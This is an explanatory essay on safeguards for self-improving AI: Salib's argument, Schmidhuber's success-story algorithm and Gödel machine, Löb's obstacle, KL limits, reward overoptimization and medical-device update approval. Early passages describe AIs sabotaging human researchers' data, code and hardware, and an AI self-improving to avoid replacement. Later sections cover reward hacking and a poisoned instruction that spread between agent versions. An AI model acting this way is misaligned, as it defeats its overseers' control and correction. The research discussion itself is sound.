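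Salib considers every order in which an AI could acquire three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and giving an improved version its own goals. He expects them to arrive in the order listed here, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of passing on goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

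The premise about goals is weak because it covers only some kinds of improvement. A system could gain faster processors or more memory without retraining. Salib replies that building better hardware would be slow and visible to people, that a great increase in speed might change a system's priorities, and that copies of a system could become rivals if each valued only its own output. These risks are real, but a system could manage some of them, for example by running copies briefly on a single task and then deleting them. A system that could prove a change harmless to its goals, in the spirit of the Gödel machine, would have no reason to avoid making it.

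Whether a system holds back from improving itself also depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose an improved version would achieve ten times as much if it kept the original goal, and nothing otherwise. If the only alternative is to stay as it is, the system does better to improve whenever the chance of keeping the goal is above 10%. Waiting until it can pass on the goal safely would be better, but only if it will still be able to improve itself then. A system that expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has other goals loses little by taking the risk now.

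Badly aligned systems may also be less cautious than well-aligned ones. A system that shares the full range of human values has much to check in a successor and much to lose if the check fails. A system with a crude goal may find the check easier, and one that gives no weight to the distant future has no reason to make it. Salib partly answers this concern by pointing out that training on a simple scoring rule can produce complicated goals that are just as hard to pass on to a successor, but this does not cover a system that ignores the distant future. He also sets aside narrow tools that have no model of their own goals, and calls people's use of them to improve AI a serious danger.

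Staff still choose the problems, so the companies' loops already look more like that excluded case than like a machine deciding its future. This doesn't test Salib's prediction about what AIs would do if they had the choice, but it does mean that a system's reluctance, even if it exists, may not slow the loop.

Salib thinks the dangerous sequences of events are either unlikely or good news. For example, if an AI solved alignment early, that would in his view show that the problem is easy enough for people to solve too. This inference fails if machines have an advantage at passing on their own goals, such as the ability to run thousands of experiments on copies of themselves. An AI could then build a successor that shares its goals while people still had no way to align either system with theirs.

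A cautious AI would not necessarily leave people in charge. Salib suggests that several such systems could cooperate to stop humans from building better ones, by corrupting researchers' data, planting bugs in their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from their own arms race. It would slow self-improvement, but the AIs would control the slowdown.

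## Schmidhuber's tests: undo what did not pay, or prove a change first

Yudkowsky's counter capped the number of unreviewed changes but did not test whether they were improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed two systems that test their own changes without human help. The success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, lets a learning system change itself freely and later undoes the changes that its reward does not justify. The Gödel machine, from 2003, makes no change until it has proved that the change is useful. Schmidhuber's team ran the success-story algorithm in simulations, while the Gödel machine is a mathematical design.

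### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner whose clock never restarts between tasks and includes the time spent on learning and testing. The learner's policy is the set of adjustable values that determine its next action. Some of these values can control learning, so the system can change how it learns.

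1. Before changing part of its policy, the system saves the old values on a stack, a store from which it removes the newest item first.
2. From time to time it runs a check. Each check ends by adding a checkpoint to the stack, which records the time and the total reward so far.
3. During a check, the system calculates its average reward per unit of time since the newest checkpoint and since the one before. If there is only one checkpoint, it uses the average over its whole life for the comparison.
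4. If the newer average is higher, the surviving changes stay.
5. Otherwise the system restores the policy it had at the newest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and returns to step 3.

Write R(t) for the total reward up to time t, and t₁ to tₖ for the surviving checkpoints. After every check, the following holds:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ).

Suppose a system made changes A, B and C just after checkpoints at times 100, 200 and 300. It runs a check at time 400, when its total reward is 90.

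| Starting point | Reward by then | Reward since | Average per unit of time since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life, time 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.225 |
| Change A, time 100 | 10 | 80 | 0.267 |
| Change B, time 200 | 30 | 60 | 0.300 |
| Change C, time 300 | 70 | 20 | 0.200 |

The average reward rate since C is below the average since B, so the system restores the values from before C. It keeps B and A because the average since B is above the average since A, which is above the average over the system's whole life. The system discards C even though reward was still arriving at twice the rate of the first 100 units of time, because each success raises the standard for the next change. B's average deliberately includes the reward earned after C, since an early change may be valuable mainly for the later changes it makes possible.

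In one experiment, a simulated agent had to find four goals in a maze, then five, six and seven. A search procedure tried programs, and after each success a learning rule raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. When the agent carried its experience from one set of goals to the next, the learning rule alone needed about 1.82 million steps in total. Adding the success-story algorithm cut this to about 873,000, and 63 changes survived instead of 996. The ability to undo changes also partly replaced damping, because it made the size of each change less important. With the algorithm, the agent solved every task at every learning rate the team tried, whereas only low rates worked without it.

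In another experiment, the policy contained the instructions that modified it. The system learned to compute a series of increasingly complex formulas, and about 200 of its roughly 500,000 changes survived. The design let the system choose how many rewards to earn before its next check, but Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the number at five here. A change that stopped all reward would therefore have stopped the checks too. The system kept a small probability of choosing any instruction, which made a permanent stop unlikely.

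### What undoing misses

The algorithm evaluates each change on a single stretch of experience, requiring no minimum margin and making no allowance for random variation. Suppose the system in the example had received a lucky 25 extra units of reward just before time 400. The average since C would have been 0.45, against 0.425 since B, and the algorithm would have kept C. If reward then continued at 0.2 per unit of time, a check at time 500 would remove C, along with anything the system had built on it. The algorithm can therefore keep a bad change for a while because of good luck, or remove a good one because of bad luck or a harder task. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, only an empty history of changes passes the test.

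The test also happens after any damage is done, and restoring the earlier policy does not reverse what the system has done in the world. This mattered little in the maze, where the agent returned to the start before each new program.

A harmful change also survives if it does not reduce reward. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a different system, in which one AI agent rewrote another's instructions. Tasks in a tampered benchmark led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. An undo rule based on reward would have removed the instruction only if the insecure code lowered the score.

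### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, moved the test to before the change. The machine takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, which run side by side. The searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. They describe:

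- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware;
- what is known about the environment, including probabilities;
- the rewards, the costs of computing and the overall goal, written as a utility function;
- the machine's own initial program;
- the standard rules of arithmetic and probability.

The searcher tests small programs that construct proofs, and gives more time to those with higher initial probabilities. In phase i, a program with probability P gets up to 2ⁱP steps, so one with a probability of 1/8 gets up to one step in phase 3 and 128 in phase 10. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and none of them can insert an invalid step.

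The search succeeds when it proves that switching to a particular rewrite at a stated time has higher expected utility than not switching. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace all of the software, including the searcher and the utility function. It can adopt a new utility function only if doing so has higher expected utility under the old one.

"Not switching" means continuing to search, so its value includes the gains from any rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. A rewrite that deletes the searcher would raise this to 1.5 per step, or 1,500 in total. If the unchanged machine would find a rewrite worth 2 per step after another 100 steps, it would earn 100 + 1,800 = 1,900 by waiting. With correct axioms, it could not prove that the first rewrite was better than waiting. If the first rewrite kept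 the searcher running at full speed, the machine would earn 150 + 1,800 = 1,950 by switching, and could accept the rewrite.

This comparison is the basis of Schmidhuber's claim that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". The phrase means only that switching now is better than waiting for the machine's own searcher to find something else, not that the new program is the best one possible. The claim also assumes that the goal can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. In practice the axioms must also be true, because consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware or the environment, and a valid proof can then support a harmful rewrite. An axiom writer could overlook something, just as the X-15's engineers did not foresee an experiment that arced at high altitude.

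The utility function is still a proxy. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action gives the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to perform that action faster.

The fallback is to keep the current program and continue searching. There is no gain limit, because the first accepted rewrite can replace everything at once. When asked what would prevent later changes from being destructive, Schmidhuber answered that the first proof already accounts for all their consequences. Safety therefore depends entirely on that proof.

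### Useful proofs are hard to obtain

Engineers usually adopt a change to a learning system because it performs better in tests. To prove the same improvement, a Gödel machine would need axioms from which the system's future performance follows. Nobody knows how to write such axioms for a large neural network working with people. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the machine can in principle handle uncertainty, so the difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof. Better automated theorem provers would shorten the search for a proof but would not supply a true description of the world.

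Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. He replies that people face the same limits of proof, and that the machine only has to show which option is better, without calculating the value of either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine may be provably worth the moment it takes to install. This reply works for such changes but is weaker for those without a proof, because people can accept some risk of error in return for improvements that a Gödel machine would never make. Later designs named after it, including the Statistical Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaced the proof with tests.

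The search may also never end. A commenter in the online discussion *AI reflection problem* considers cases in which the best strategy is uncomputable, or its optimality cannot be proved from the axioms. Large improvements may then be available without any proof that taking one now is better than searching further. The theorem of Moser and colleagues about automated gates does not apply to the machine, because the machine does not have to reach a decision, but for the same reason it may never change itself.

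### Löb's obstacle

A second objection concerns a machine that wants to build a successor using the same proof system, T. Suppose the successor will take an action only if it proves in T that the action is at least as good as a safe default. The current machine would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that it is good enough.
2. If T proves that an action is good enough, then it is.
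3. Therefore the successor's actions will be good enough.

The second step causes the trouble. Gödel had shown that a consistent system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 goes further:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

So if T could prove the second step for every action, it would prove that every action is good enough, including disastrous ones. A person may have good reason to believe that T is reliable, but the machine cannot prove this within T.

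Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked through this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Their agent has a conservative fallback. An untrusted component suggests an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default, and a verifier checks the proof. If the proof fails, the agent takes the default action, which could be to do nothing. If the agent uses standard set theory, it cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite into a similar agent.

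The Gödel machine has a further difficulty because its default is to remain a Gödel machine. It cannot rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the unchanged machine might adopt the best possible policy by accident. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than staying as it is.

That conclusion does not hold in the simplest cases. Schmidhuber describes a machine that could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly but is busy with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. The machine can prove that waiting loses at least one reward, whatever it might prove later. The obstacle matters when the value of a rewrite depends on the successor's future proofs, as it does in open-ended self-improvement.

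Schmidhuber's paper does not discuss Löb's theorem. He says more generally that Gödel's limits "should not worry us", because a machine that cannot prove a change useful simply does not make it. This rule protects the machine from bad changes if its axioms are true, but it does not show that the machine will ever improve in the cases that matter most. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine would have to prove what it needs from those axioms.

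### Tiling agents

Adding the second step as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to show what can go wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proof that a later version will, so waiting seems safe. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody presses the button. Under ordinary set theory, the same obstacle that blocks good rewrites prevents the agent from completing this argument, so it takes the default action and presses the button.

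Researchers have looked for "tiling" agents, which can approve similar successors without running into the paradox. The name refers to the way the pattern repeats from one version to the next. One solution uses a series of proof systems. T₀ is standard set theory, and each higher system adds the assumption that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, and so on down to T₀. After seven rewrites, the agent can no longer justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares found this unsatisfactory, but it works as a gain limit by capping the number of rewrites. If people controlled access to stronger systems, they would have to approve each further set of rewrites, much as Yudkowsky's programmers validated improvements.

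Another solution uses an endless sequence of true systems, each of which can rely on the next for one class of statements. These statements claim that something holds at every point in time, and a computer can check them up to any given point. An example is "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". "The button gets pressed eventually" does not qualify, because no finite wait proves it false. With this sequence, the agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares fit rewards into this form by giving later rewards less weight, so the total stays finite.

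These results also require the agent to prove some favourable facts about its environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain environments described as networks of causes and effects meet this requirement.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) in *Understanding Trust*, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. But using probabilities is not enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to avoid Löb's obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

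## Step limits in reinforcement learning

A Gödel machine may replace all of its code at once, but only with a proof that covers everything that follows. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers have proved the more modest result that measurements taken before an adjustment can guarantee an improvement if the adjustment is small enough. Limits on the size of these adjustments are the most widely used damping in machine learning. They help keep training stable, but they are much less reliable when the reward is a poor measure of what people want.

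### Mixing in a little of the new policy

A large update is risky because the system evaluates the new policy with estimates from situations the old policy reached, and the new policy may reach different ones. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that the old estimates are a good guide only if both policies visit similar situations, which they do if the policies are similar.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea called conservative policy iteration. At each step, the system follows the proposed policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. Write A for the proposed policy's average advantage, which is the extra reward expected from taking one of its actions and then going back to the old policy. The average covers the situations that the old policy visits. In outline, the proof is:

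1. When the system first takes an action from the proposed policy, it is still in a situation that the old policy reaches, so the expected gain is A. It takes such actions with probability α, so the gain is proportional to αA.
2. That action may lead to situations the old policy rarely visits. A second action from the proposed policy could do harm there, because A does not cover those situations.
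3. Harm therefore requires at least two such actions, and its expected size is at most proportional to α².

Halving α halves the gain but quarters the possible harm, so a positive A guarantees an improvement if α is small enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. With performance measured on the same scale as a single reward, a simplified form of the result is

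change in performance ≥ αA/(1 − γ) − 2α²R/(1 − γ)².

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, this gives:

| Share of the new policy, α | Gain | Largest possible harm | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.0003 | +0.0009 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | +0.00125 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

The guaranteed improvement is largest at α = (1 − γ)A/4R, which is 0.25% here. At 1%, the system may still improve, but the proof no longer rules out a loss. The method estimates A before every update. As a conservative fallback, it stops and keeps the current policy once the estimate falls below a threshold.

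The guarantee requires a lot of data. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested the method on a four-by-four grid, and it did not collect enough data to make a single change during their experiment. They note that Kakade and Langford meant the analysis to show how the method scales, not to serve as a practical safety guarantee. The method is also hard to extend to large systems, which have to approximate the value of each action. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version for such systems had kept the guarantee for each step.

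### Trust regions and clipping

Mixing is awkward with neural networks, because the system would have to keep every network it had mixed in. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any small change of policy. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an old policy P and a new policy Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

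where the sum runs over the possible actions x. Suppose a system turns left or right with equal probability. If an update raises the probability of turning left to 57%, the KL divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.57) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.43) ≈ 0.01.

The KL divergence is 0.51 at 90% and infinite at 100%, because at 100% the new policy never takes an action that the old one took half the time. Swapping the two policies can change the value, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance.

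In the extended guarantee, the system subtracts a penalty from the estimated gain. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage of any action. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600. A change with a KL divergence of 0.01 would need an estimated gain of more than 396 to be approved, but the estimated gain cannot exceed 100 in this case.

Schulman and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and capped the KL at 0.01 per update in all their experiments. They applied the cap to the average over situations, although the proof requires a limit in every situation. They also ignored errors in the estimated advantages. The resulting method, TRPO, lacks the original guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a weaker one, which limits how much performance can fall in a single update.

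Simulated hopping and walking robots learned to move forward with TRPO's cap. They did not learn to do so with a similar method that used a fixed penalty, even at the best step size found for it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a simpler successor that limits the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. With a clip range of 0.2, raising the probability of an action that turned out well no longer improves the training objective once that probability has risen by 20%, for example from 10% to 12%. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them, and *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes it as a heuristic limit.

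*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, also tested a self-adjusting penalty, which performed worse than clipping. After each update, the system doubles the penalty if the KL is more than 1.5 times its target, and halves it if the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5. The same kind of rule set the MH-96's gain.

### Small steps add up

A limit on each step does not limit the total change. To see how far a policy can drift, it helps to use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If there are only two actions, it is simply the change in the probability of either one. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies a standard inequality to TRPO:

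total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 between successive policies allows a total variation distance of up to √0.005, or about 0.07. If every step goes in the same direction, the total could reach 0.99 after 14 steps, and from about that point the inequality rules out nothing. Actual drift is a little slower, because the same KL allows smaller changes when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If each step uses its full allowance of 0.01, an action's probability goes from 1% to 99% in 20 steps. For comparison, Schulman and colleagues ran TRPO for 500 updates on each video game they tested.

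A limit on the average KL can also allow a large change in a rare situation. If a situation accounts for 1% of what the system encounters and the policy changes nowhere else, the KL there can reach 1 in a single update, enough to raise an action's probability from 50% to about 96%.

Steps in real training seem to add up rather than cancel out. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models with PPO and found that the KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the steps had been in random directions, it would have grown roughly in proportion to their number.

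Language-model developers therefore often add a second restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to score highly with the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective as the average of

reward − β × KL(current model‖reference model).

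The reference is a fixed copy, often of the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the copy does not change, the penalty grows as the model drifts further from it, however small the steps. In terms of the earlier feedback examples, the penalty pulls the model back towards a fixed point, while a step limit only slows the drift.

The penalty does not measure how good an answer is. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if the reference model considers two outputs equally likely, the reward alone determines their relative probability. At the optimum, the output with the higher score becomes e^(difference in score/β) times as likely as the other. A difference of 1 makes it 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1, even if the reward model has ranked the two outputs wrongly.

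### Keeping the old policy until the data favour the new one

Thomas and colleagues replaced the guarantee based on small steps with a test. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an acceptable probability of error. The system then works from records of past behaviour:

1. It uses a fifth of the records to search for one candidate policy.
2. It estimates the candidate's performance from the other four fifths, giving more weight to past runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce.
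3. It calculates a lower confidence bound, a value that the candidate's true performance should exceed with, say, 95% probability.
4. It adopts the candidate if this bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and keeps the old policy.

The search cannot use the records from the final test, so it cannot pick a candidate that fits them only by chance. The test also tends to limit large changes, even without a separate step limit. If each of ten actions in a past run is twice as likely under the candidate, that run gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A few such runs can dominate the estimate, which widens the uncertainty and lowers the bound.

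In a simulation of a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version of the test never changed the policy with 50 recorded runs but found improvements with 900. Versions that made convenient but not quite true statistical assumptions needed less data. Thomas and colleagues then repeated the procedure as new data came in, in simulations and with an advertising model built from a large company's data. The procedure wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, well below the 5% they allowed.

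That 5% applies to each round. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally gave the chance of at least one error over k rounds as at most twice the chance for a single round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected the multiplier from two to k. Without an error budget for the whole series, ten rounds at 5% could carry a risk of up to 50%. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same and that the recorded reward is the right thing to measure.

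### When the proxy keeps rising and quality falls

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when the reward is only a proxy. Human judges would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

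They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, in most runs without a penalty for leaving the starting model. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL from the starting model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

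The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best of 10 answers has an average gold score of 0.83, the best of 147 reaches the peak of 1.00, and the best of 60,000 falls to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

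Scores for single answers vary much more than the averages. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, an answer about a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the answer with the highest proxy score was a passable one about a pothole.

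A distance limit can prevent this decline if it stops the model before the peak. But the proxy score does not show where the peak is, so someone has to check the answers with a better measure. Larger proxies and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores. The size of the language model mattered little. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

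The KL penalty did no better than stopping early. At any given KL from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated that covering the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh human comparisons and a new proxy for each round, would raise the final score by bd ln k. This untested calculation assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last.

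The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons. The same reinforcement learning formula fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### Errors too large for the penalty

Gao and colleagues found a decline at large distances. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a proxy with heavy-tailed errors can fail even when the KL is close to zero. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

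Suppose the proxy wrongly gives a score of one million to a certain kind of nonsense, which the reference model produces once in a billion answers. A new policy produces it once in 10,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by about 100. The KL is only about

0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.000000001) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.001.

The answers are no better than before in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.001 could raise the average by at most about 0.05.

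The theorem shows that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the score within the limit. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, its average stays close to its starting value when the KL is tiny. If instead quality and error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty.

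Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most of the scores they sampled looked roughly normal, but one set was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input in 1% of its answers would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02, so the search found no evidence that these reward models have the weakness the theorem describes. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them, and they thought training would more often lead to other policies.

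These findings do not explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment, since independent errors without heavy tails should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of quality, and that answers that exploit the proxy's mistakes may also tend to be bad. This seems likely, so developers cannot count on the favourable case. Capping the reward itself would rule out the extreme case, but it can distort tasks where very large gains and losses really occur, such as trading shares.

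### Setting the limit since 2025

Gao and colleagues found the peak by experiment but had no clear formula for how it depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed quality, and people compare M pairs of them. With a KL limit of K, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

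√min(ln M, K).

A KL limit well below ln M leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. Moving beyond ln M cannot bring further real improvement and may exploit the proxy's errors. The limit should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the KL that the data can support and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%.

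Tests of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. As the data grew, the best gold score closely followed √(ln M), though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than reinforcement learning. The formula gives developers a reason to tighten the limit when feedback is scarce, but it does not give an exact limit. It also assumes that quality is normally distributed, which excludes the heavy tails that worried Kwa and colleagues.

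Another recent approach steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, rather than limiting how far the model moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this by favouring "flat" solutions, where small changes to the model's parameters make little difference to the reward. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments, producing answers that a GPT judge preferred and stopping models from fooling an AI grader on mathematics tasks. The evidence favours this approach over limiting distance alone, because the harm a move does depends on how accurate the reward is there, not only on how far the model moves.

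The same study found that resetting the reference model during training also led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards. But each reset moves the point from which the penalty measures drift, so the penalty no longer limits the total drift. Likewise, when a company trains each new model with the previous one as its reference, every model may stay close to its predecessor while the tenth is very different from the first.

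## Medical prediction models that update themselves

A hospital prediction model that its maker keeps retraining can drift in the same way as a chain of language models, so whoever approves each update has to choose which earlier version to compare it with.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, give the example of ContaCT, which checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist. Its maker's evaluation found a sensitivity of 87% (the share of blockages it detected) and a specificity of 89% (the share of other scans it correctly cleared). The maker might later want to train it on more scans or add data from health records. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. *Diachronic and synchronic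 variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes this dilemma, known as the update problem. Approving a model that keeps learning may expose patients to risks that develop later, while approving only locked models gives up much of the benefit of learning.

### Allowing a small loss

Requiring every update to be more accurate than the current model would block some useful ones, such as a version that costs less to run or works with a new scanner. Under a non-inferiority test, an update instead passes if the data show that it is not worse than the current model by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Researchers use the same kind of test to compare new drugs with existing ones.

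Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point of accuracy, and the maker tests both versions on 10,000 patients. If one version is right and the other wrong for 4% of them, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The candidate then passes a test at the usual 5% level if its measured accuracy is no more than 0.67 points below the incumbent's.

| True accuracy of the candidate | Chance of approval |
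|---|---|
| Equal to the incumbent | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 points worse | 80% |
| 0.8 points worse | 26% |
| 1 point worse | 5% |

With sixteen times as many patients, a candidate that is 0.8 points worse would pass the test 99% of the time. More data makes it easier to confirm that a loss is within the margin, but does not prevent the loss.

### Bio-creep

If each update only has to match the latest version, these losses add up. With a margin of 1 point, twenty approved updates could lower accuracy from 90% to 70% without any of them failing its test. A candidate that is worse by the full margin rarely passes, but smaller losses can add up to the same total. In the example above, a maker that proposed fifty candidates, each half a point worse than the current version, would get about forty approved and lose the same 20 points.

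Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. They consider the risk greater for software because makers can update it quickly and cheaply. A maker may cause the decline with good intentions, for example by simplifying a model so that it needs fewer measurements. The motive may also be commercial, as when drug companies have made changes of no medical value to extend patents or make their products harder for competitors to match.

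### Six approval policies

In the study, a developer proposes a new model at each time step and may use all the data observed so far to design it. The approval policy evaluates the model only on patients seen after the proposal, because the developer could have trained it on the earlier ones. A proposal expires if it is not approved within a set number of steps.

A candidate is acceptable relative to an earlier version if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity is more than 5 points lower, and at least one of them is higher. Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

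- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed keeps the first model.
- Reset tests each candidate against the latest approved version.
- Baseline tests each candidate against the first version.
- BAC, short for "bad approval count", tests each candidate against every version approved so far and caps the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more errors when the model is improving.

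A bad approval is the approval of a model that is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. Approving a model 2 points below the latest version but 6 points below the first is therefore a bad approval, even if a comparison with the latest version alone would allow it. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps to at most 0.2. It compares the new model with the oldest version first and stops at the first failed comparison, so it can make many comparisons without using a stricter significance level for each.

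BABR also looks for benchmarks, which are approved versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark with no margin allowed. It limits the following ratio to 0.2:

expected bad approvals / (1 + expected new benchmarks).

Each new benchmark thus increases the maker's error budget. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable relative to the other.

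### Results in simulation

The study's preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), gives the detailed figures, which are averages over 50 runs. The table shows specificity, and sensitivity followed the same pattern.

| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse: final | Candidates rise and fall: final | Retraining on more data: average over the run | Large improvements: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
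| Blind | no better than chance | 71.2% | 92.8% | 79.0% |
| Fixed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% | 88.4% | 77.8% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% | 87.9% | 77.0% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 75.7% |

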